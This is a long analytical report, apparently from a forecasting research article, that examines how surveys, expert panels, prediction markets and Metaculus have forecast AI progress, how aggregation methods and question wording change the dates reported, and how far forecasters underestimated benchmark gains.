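A respondent might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two points exactly but usually not three. A curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years instead of 50, which is close enough.

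Other fits were much worse. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of the milestone taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. This happened because the fitting method treated a five-point error near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. Adamczewski estimates that the method fit more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly. But most of the original fits were acceptable, and the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three points.

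The third step matters far more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. Averaging the probabilities for each year, as Metaculus does for dates, avoids this problem but gives doubters a lot of influence over the later part of the curve. If a quarter of respondents put the chance at practically zero for the next thousand years, the average can't rise above 75% in that time, even if everyone else is certain, whereas the median passes 80% as soon as more than half of the respondents do.

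Adamczewski preferred a median. He also combined the answers to two questions that the original analysts had kept apart, one about tasks and one about occupations. These are the years in which the combined curves reach three levels of probability:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

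The same set of answers can therefore produce a headline year of 2047, 2073 or 2110, and the year for an 80% chance can be 2103 or more than seven centuries later. Adamczewski doesn't claim that the last row is correct. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and chose it mainly for a convenient mathematical property. He is much surer that analysts should show the range of opinion. For 2048, when his combined curve reaches 20%, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%.

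Earlier charts from the survey showed little of this range. They had a narrow band around the average curve, which a reader could easily mistake for the spread of expert opinion. The band showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, which can be very precise with thousands of respondents even if they disagree widely. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

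In the 2024 round, the 50% year for tasks was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. A change of method can move the date by much more than that, so the two dates are comparable only if the analysts used the same method for both rounds.

### Why tasks and occupations are 56 years apart

AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply. In the 2024 survey, the year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The published 2023 figures were further apart, at 2047 and 2116.

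Logically, the occupations date shouldn't be later than the tasks date, because machines that can do every task a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. According to the survey paper, the reason for the gap is unclear, though the definitions and the way the questions were framed may both contribute.

The question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations doesn't, so respondents may be allowing for wars or bans. This difference in wording can't explain much of the gap. In 2023, respondents gave the milestone an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. For disruption to explain the whole gap, they would have to think a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation in that time was about 65% likely.

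The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents forecast the automation of several particular occupations before they are asked about full automation of labor. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's physical work may imagine the jobs that are hardest to automate, while the more abstract phrase "every task" may bring to mind what AI already does well. People may also hear "full automation of labor" as a prediction about mass unemployment, even though both questions include an instruction to consider what is feasible and ignore whether employers adopt it. AI Impacts could test the first idea by asking some respondents about full automation of labor without first asking about particular occupations.

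Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In a 2023 survey, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability after a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. The two groups' estimates for a 50% chance differed by two decades, although both read the same definition.

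These effects suggest that many researchers work out a date only when asked, and that the way the question is asked affects their answer. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from their receiving different versions of the survey. Both the tasks date and the occupations date have moved earlier since 2022, so the survey may still be useful for showing changes in opinion, more than for giving a date.

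Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 survey asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. In 2024, the general version of the question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, so using the mean instead of the median changed the result about as much as the wording had in 2023.

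Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Even specialists can misstate the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the earlier milestone as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

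### Two panels with the same median

LEAP keeps apart two things that a single curve mixes together: how unsure each expert is, and how much the experts differ. Its measure of the total variation in a forecast is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and it has two parts:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' central forecasts

Two invented panels each have five members who forecast an AI system's score on a test. The standard deviation of a member's forecast, which is the square root of its variance, measures that member's own uncertainty. If the forecast is bell-shaped, the member thinks the score has about a two-thirds chance of being within one standard deviation of their central forecast.

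| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecasts | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 35, 45, 60, 75, 85 |
| Median | 60 | 60 |
| Each member's standard deviation | 20 | 8 |
| Average of members' own variances | 400 | 64 |
| Variance of central forecasts | 2 | 340 |
| Total variance | 402 | 404 |

Both panels have a median of 60 and almost the same total variance, so a report that gave only those numbers would make them look identical. But everyone in Panel A agrees that the score is hard to predict, while most members of Panel B are fairly confident, and at least some of them must be badly wrong.

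Everyone in Panel A puts the chance that the score will pass 75 between 20% and 26%. In Panel B, two members say it is almost impossible, one says 3%, one says 50% and one says 89%. The averages are similar, at 23% and 28%, but only Panel A's members broadly agree.

Across the questions where LEAP's members could express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each expert and 51% from disagreement between them. This puts LEAP about midway between the two invented panels. The exact split depends on assumptions, because the institute has to estimate a whole distribution from a few figures per person. The split is also an overall result, so a particular question could be much closer to Panel A or Panel B. As a proportion, it doesn't measure how large the disagreement is. If every member became twice as unsure without changing their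 central forecast, the share due to disagreement would fall from 51% to about 21%, even though the experts' forecasts would be no closer together.

Experts disagreed widely on some questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. For new drugs approved in the US, the top quarter of experts expected most of the sales revenue in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

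People can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the growth of large data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panellists saw the building boom and high company valuations as signs of a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in far more revenue without many new employees. These groups would react very differently to a fall in AI stocks.

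### What the 2050 estimate refers to

When no benchmark or public record could settle a question, LEAP asks its members to predict the panel's own verdict. This gives the question a checkable answer, but members are then forecasting the panel's judgment rather than the outcome itself.

The change is easy to miss, as an early result shows. LEAP described a "slow", a "moderate" and a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 and asked experts what share of panellists would choose each one in that year. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism from a forum user called titotal. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid". An expert could be certain of that share and still believe that rapid progress had no chance of happening.

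The eighth wave's question on AGI has the same feature, and its forecast dates are conditional. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

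A newspaper could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which omits the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Someone who held both median views would give the event a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of happening by 2050. Their overall probability would reach 50% in the year when the conditional probability reached 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional probability rose steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2070, that year would be 2060.

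The condition also brings in dates from people who don't expect the event. A panellist might give AGI a 30% chance this century and say that, if it does come, it will probably be around 2085. Her date counts as much towards the median year as the date from a colleague who is 95% sure AGI will come.

The forecast is for the year the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be later than the year AGI is developed. If a system met the definition in 2044 but half the panel disputed it until 2050, a forecast of 2050 would correctly predict when the panel agreed but be six years late for AGI itself. The panel could also be too easily impressed and agree before any system met the definition.

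For the same reasons, the gap between the 2050 estimate and AI Impacts' 2042 doesn't show that one group of experts is eight years more pessimistic than the other. The 2042 milestone also covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, which should make the date later. But the estimate assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science, and no panel has to agree that the milestone has arrived, which should make the date earlier.

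## How accurate markets and platforms have been on AI questions

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will outperform people at everything by 2042 or 2050, but markets and forecasting platforms also have questions that resolve within weeks or months. Researchers have compared the prices of hundreds of thousands of contracts with what happened, though very few of those contracts were about AI.

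### Prices across all topics

Prices on both big exchanges are informative. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analyses more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and finds that prices become more accurate as closing approaches. It also finds a favourite–long-shot bias, in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones win slightly more often. Contracts under 10 cents won far too rarely for buyers to break even.

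On Polymarket, the size of this bias depends on how you weight the trades. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents (long shots) lost 19 cents per dollar, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a small gain. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents per dollar. Weighting every contract equally shrank the loss on long shots to 6 cents. Grouping related contracts, such as those on each candidate in an election, and weighting every group equally turned the loss into a 4-cent gain. Returns on long shots tended to be lower in groups with many contracts and in groups that attracted the most long-shot money.

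The time left before a contract closes matters too. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. For each topic and time before closing, Le estimated an exponent b that turns the odds implied by the price into the odds that fit the outcomes:

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

This leaves out a second term, which corrects for any general lean towards "Yes" or "No". If b is 1, prices are well calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, and correcting them is the same operation as extremizing a crowd's forecast. If b is below 1, they are too extreme. The last column below shows the result of correcting a price of 20 cents with the exponent for contracts more than a month from closing.

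| Topic on Kalshi | b, last hour | b, 24–48 hours before closing | b, more than a month before | What 20 cents would mean, more than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 21% |

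### Why these results say little about a milestone a year away

AI isn't one of the topics in the table. On Polymarket, 42.5% of the contracts fell under "Other", which includes technology launches, celebrity events and memes. There is also no sound way to pick a row for AI, because Le's model did poorly when it had to predict the pattern for one topic from the others. An AI contract might behave like a political one, because people hold strong and opposing views, or like a financial one, because it follows a published number. For a contract priced at 20 cents, the estimated probability would be 8% or 16%, depending on the row.

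Sport made up two-thirds of the Kalshi trades, so a single calibration curve for the whole exchange mostly describes games. People often bet on a game on the day it is played or while it is under way. If a team is 20 points ahead with a minute left, a price of 98 cents is easy to get right because traders can see the score. Sports prices were close to calibrated a day or two before closing, but more than a month before, they were far too close to 50%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that even within sport, calibration doesn't change steadily as the event approaches, a pattern that pooled analyses hide.

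A platform's record can look better when its forecasts are scored close to resolution. In March 2023, Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all topics when averaged over each question's lifetime, and a lower, better score of about 0.092 when measured at resolution.

Evidence about distant events is scarcer. Le's longest category starts at one month, so it groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have two years left. Page and Clemen (2013) found biases in distant Intrade contracts using 1,787 markets that lasted more than a month, but their data predate the interest that Kalshi and Polymarket now pay on some positions. In February 2026, Maresca noted that no contract with more than a year and a half to run had resolved since the interest payments began.

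Recent data also over-represent contracts that resolved quickly, because when calculating returns, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count a purchase in March 2026 only if the contract resolved by the end of that month.

### AI contracts on real-money markets

No published study appears to isolate AI contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi. The closest category is Polymarket's "Tech" label, which is broader than AI and covers 3,656 (0.6%) of the resolved contracts in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data. Long shots under this label lost 18.9% of the money spent on them, so they paid out about 81% as often as their prices implied.

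If the same were true of the AI bubble contract, a price of 6 cents would mean a chance of about 4.9%. The margin of error runs from 3.5% to 6.3%, so 6% could also be right. Tech contracts at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8%, so a price of 94 cents would mean a chance of about 94.8%. Biases of this size matter to someone who buys hundreds of long shots, but they should hardly change a newspaper reader's conclusions.

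Prices in the middle of the range may be less reliable. Across all topics, with every contract weighted equally, buyers lost most at around 20 to 25 cents and gained most at around 60 cents. Many AI contracts trade at mid-range prices, but there is no separate figure for them.

Nobody seems to have collected a large set of resolved "best model" or release-date contracts along with their prices at fixed times before closing, and individual results can't replace such a study. In the two 2026 "best model" contracts that Anthropic won, traders had priced Google at 74% and 65%, which gives squared errors of 0.55 and 0.42. But both contracts depended on the same race, and Anthropic's lead accounts for both misses, so they are closer to one mistake than two.

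### Metaculus's record on AI

There is more evidence from Metaculus, although most of it is old. In 2023, Metaculus analyzed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community prediction's average Brier score was 0.207, against 0.126 for all topics at about the same time. A critic had claimed that performance on AI was "near chance", citing a score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions, and that 0.207 was clearly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

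That is a low bar. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions resolve "Yes", so someone who answered 30% every time, without reading the questions, would score 0.21. If the 64 AI questions resolved "Yes" at a similar rate, the community's score was barely better than that.

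In an earlier set of 41 AI questions, the community forecast whether particular developments would happen by given dates, and 11 of them did. Its Brier score was 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.196 that a constant forecast of 27% would have scored. Nobody could have known in advance that 27% was the right constant, but the comparison suggests that forecasters had trouble telling which developments were more likely. They also expected too much progress, since the median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen.

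Metaculus's best defence is that AI questions are hard. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 40% should expect a Brier score of 0.24. Metaculus simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that every community prediction gave the true probability, and the score was worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Its record is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. But a well-calibrated forecast near 50% gives little help to someone deciding which milestone to prepare for.

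The Metaculus Prediction, the site's former weighted and extremized aggregate, did better on these questions, scoring 0.182, but only slightly better across all topics.

### Too sure about numbers

Forecasts of quantities reveal a different weakness. On 16 early Metaculus questions about AI-related numbers, only two outcomes landed in the middle 50% of the forecast, the range between its 25th and 75th percentiles. A calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be

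(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536

or about 0.2%. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get no hits, one hit and two hits.

Both hits were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, a number that tends to follow a trend. Other quantities depended on events that forecasters hadn't considered. For example, one result was far outside expectations because bitcoin mining had raised the price of graphics chips.

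Of the 16 outcomes, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress. The two that fell within the forecast ranges were both slightly on the slow side, so eight of the 14 misses were faster than forecast and six were slower. This points to overconfidence rather than a consistent bias about the pace of AI. Wider ranges would have improved the forecasts, whereas shifting them all towards faster progress would have improved some and made others worse.

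The community's forecasts look much better at first in Metaculus's later analysis of 88 questions about dates and quantities. Their continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, where lower is better, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over each question's range. This score treats a forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the answer will fall below each possible value, and averages their Brier scores.

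But overconfident forecasts can also do well on this measure. A forecaster who put 100% on a single value every time and always missed by a tenth of the range would score 0.10, nearly as good as the community's score. In the comments under Metaculus's post, one of the analysts acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions of this kind. Extremizing made the overconfidence worse, which helps explain why the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103 here, slightly behind the community.

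### The 2025 forecasting survey

A more recent survey by AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of its 421 participants with what happened. Most had found the survey through X or a newsletter, so they were closer to a Metaculus crowd than to an expert panel. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

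| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
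| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exact, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Some participants had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores there, because a model that wins security contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

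Forecasters did much worse on revenue. The OpenAI part of the starting figure was out of date, from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only some of the error. With the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, the usual assumption that revenue would double or triple gives at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Benchmark percentages are also easier to forecast than revenue in one respect, because they can't go above 100%.

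The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median probability given to an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, but three decisions by one company are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI removed the category.

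These comparisons test only the middle of the crowd's forecasts, not how often the results fell within people's ranges, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters are still as overconfident about numbers as they were on the 16 Metaculus questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a 2026 edition of the survey, but most of its questions can't be scored until the year is over.

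### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Olympiad coordinators had officially graded Google DeepMind's answers, according to a statement by its head, Demis Hassabis, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Several markets had covered this milestone, and their prices differed widely.

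Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* would resolve yes only if an AI earned a gold-medal score under the same time limits as human contestants and reliable publications reported it within a month of the contest. The probability was 43% in April 2025, and 52% and 69% at other times. Another Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, excluded experimental models that nobody outside the company had seen. It stood at 12% and had only nine traders.

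The real-money contracts named organisations to verify the win. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which traded at about 30 cents in April, named the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, and XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a separate AI mathematics prize. Polymarket's contract relied on the same contest and prize, according to the rules in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, an online record of the contract's trades. Polymarket's contract drew about $1 million in volume from 929 traders, and a "Yes" cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades.

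Traders were almost certain that the Polymarket contract would settle "No", although two companies had announced gold-medal scores. The rules required an AI to win the challenge or the prize, and the July scores were achieved outside both. A trader who correctly predicted those scores and held "Yes" shares until settlement would have lost the whole stake.

One Manifold user had noticed that real-money markets stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. The contracts' wording could explain the gap, even if people are no more cautious with real money. If traders gave a gold-medal score a 70% chance, and thought the named organisations had a 43% chance of recognising it in time, they would price the stricter real-money contract at about 30 cents.

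The wording also affects how accurate a price looks afterwards. A price of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 as a forecast that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score, but only 0.09 as a forecast of the contract, which settled "No". A price that misled everyone who read only the headline could therefore improve a market's record.

Traders also seem to have read too much into the lack of news before the announcement. On one market, the odds were still around 50% a week before it, then fell to about 26% as no company said it was taking part. But the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies not to share results until independent experts had verified them, so the silence was weak evidence.

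That doesn't make 50% a bad forecast. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. If one more problem had been like the sixth, both companies could have missed gold with the same models.

Polymarket offered the contract again for 2026 with the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows "Yes" at 82 cents in June, on total volume of about $6,000. One recent purchase was for 66 cents. The traders may have expected an AI to win one of the named competitions this time, or remembered the previous year's news and not read the rules.

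### How much information 64 questions contain

The outcomes of different AI questions often share a cause. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. A forecaster who didn't anticipate o3 would have been wrong about both benchmarks.

The earlier formula for bots that make similar mistakes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), also applies to questions. Nobody has measured the correlation between forecast errors on Metaculus's AI questions, but if it were 0.1, 64 questions would count as about 9 independent ones (64/7.3), and a thousand would count as fewer than 10. Adding more questions about the same models in the same year therefore helps very little, and a useful record has to cover many years.

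Correlation between the questions would weaken Metaculus's claim to have clearly beaten chance. If the squared errors on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 64 independent questions has a standard error of 0.025, so the score of 0.207 is 1.7 standard errors better than the chance score of 0.25. With 9 independent questions, the standard error is 0.067 and the gap is only 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Correlation would also weaken the critics' case, because even a calibrated forecaster would get bad scores more often.

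The 0.2% figure for the 16 numeric questions has the same problem, since one turbulent year could push many outcomes outside their ranges. But a sudden acceleration or slowdown in AI would have pushed most of them in the same direction. Overconfidence is still the better explanation because some outcomes were above their ranges and others were below.

This problem is much larger in studies of market prices, because thousands of trades can depend on one outcome. When Le accounted for the dependence between trades on the same event, the standard errors were roughly 50 times as large as when every trade was treated as independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so about 2,500 trades contained as much information as one independent observation.

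### Which questions get scored

Questions about when an event will happen can be misleading if you look only at those that have resolved. A question stays open until its event happens, so the first to resolve are mostly those whose events came earlier than expected. In an early set of 41 such questions about AI on Metaculus, seven had resolved. Six of the seven events happened before the median forecast date, and five of those six came before even the 25th percentile. From those seven alone, AI seemed to be moving much faster than forecasters expected.

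Across all 41 events, however, forecasters had if anything expected progress to be faster than it was. They had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Their forecasts implied that about six or more of those 11 should have happened, but only four had. With so few questions, the difference could be chance.

Other questions never enter the accuracy record. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. Someone who wrote many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones but hadn't done so 18 months later.

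Easy questions can also improve a score without any improvement in forecasting. Suppose Metaculus had asked another 64 AI questions about very unlikely events, such as whether a particular large company would go bankrupt that month. If the community had said 1% each time and none of the events had happened, its average score on AI would have fallen from 0.207 to 0.104, which is better than the site's 0.126 for all topics.

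## How accurate experts and superforecasters have been on AI progress

Metaculus's mixed record on AI doesn't show whether specialists, or people with a proven talent for forecasting, would do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested both groups in 2022, and some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked too. Both groups usually expected AI to score lower on tests than it did. Their forecasts of its effects on jobs and economic growth have been more accurate so far.

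### The 2022 tournament

Over four months ending in October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

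But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but even the median didn't beat the rule that continues the trend.

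On AI, the two groups were not level. These are the chances they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
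| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute counts the 2025 Olympiad results as a gold medal, although Polymarket's contract on that milestone settled "No".

Suppose each column came from a single forecaster. The chance of all four outcomes happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, but the outcomes were related, because better language models raised all the scores together. Both groups were badly surprised, though perhaps only by how much language models improved.

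Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their error on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. A general tendency to expect little change could explain both results, rather than a particular blind spot about AI.

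### LEAP's forecasts against the results

LEAP's panel started forecasting in 2025, when AI was already improving quickly, but its members still underestimated the test scores AI would soon achieve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with results. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025.

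Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most members' forecasts. The median expert expected 75% by 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the benchmark's questions in June 2026, so the 94% score is on a slightly different test from the one members were forecasting. But the 40% score came before the correction and was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

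The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, is harder to interpret. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

The two scores may be only three problems apart. According to a comment under the institute's report, the hard set contained 15 problems, so five correct answers would be 33% and eight would be 53%. No published explanation of the difference has turned up. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the higher score could come from a later set, or it could come from a better attempt at the same one.

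With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate on such problems of anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Members were also forecasting the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Members who judged the models' ability correctly could still have forecast too low if they didn't allow for this. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, according to the comment, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than it looked.

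In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the early version of Mythos, which METR added during the survey, had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

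Forecasts of company revenue were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

He also says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Members had seen LEAP's original starting value of 2%, not the revised 4.1%, so a member who answered 4% expected the share to double. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panel underestimated how much people used AI at work but overestimated how fast that use was growing.

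Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that none has appeared. They deserve some credit, since people were predicting mass unemployment at the time. But national employment rarely changes much in a year or two, so a rule of "no change" would have done as well. Forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expects white-collar employment to have grown by 2% by then, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued.

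### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and both fit the panel's forecasts. One is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

The METR forecasts have the same pattern. To go from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the trend over 2019–2025 as a whole. Recent growth was much faster. Two forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Doubling every four months would give a horizon of 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

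His other reason concerns the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. On such a curve the score itself doesn't rise by a constant amount each year. What grows steadily is the odds of a correct answer:

s / (1 − s)

where s is the score. Suppose a benchmark score goes from 5% to 10% in a year. The odds have grown by a factor of 2.11. Someone who adds five points a year and someone who multiplies the odds by 2.11 soon disagree:

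| Year | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 69% |

The two forecasts are close for a year, and then the straight line falls far behind.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. As a rough check, extending that trend by nine months gives 70% if the score keeps gaining points at the same rate, or 91% if the odds of a correct answer keep multiplying at the same rate. The reported score for September 2026 was 94%, although on the corrected problems. The LEAP members who forecast in the summer of 2025 couldn't have made this exact calculation because they didn't know the year-end score.

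Assuming an S-curve can also make forecasts too high. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly through the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was seven points above the actual result of 80.9%. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, because the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems. A logistic forecast has to assume a ceiling, and progress can stall well below 100% if some problems are faulty or unusually hard.

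### The mathematics almost nobody expected

The largest apparent error concerns open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on Navier–Stokes, which mathematicians have not yet accepted, and in October it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

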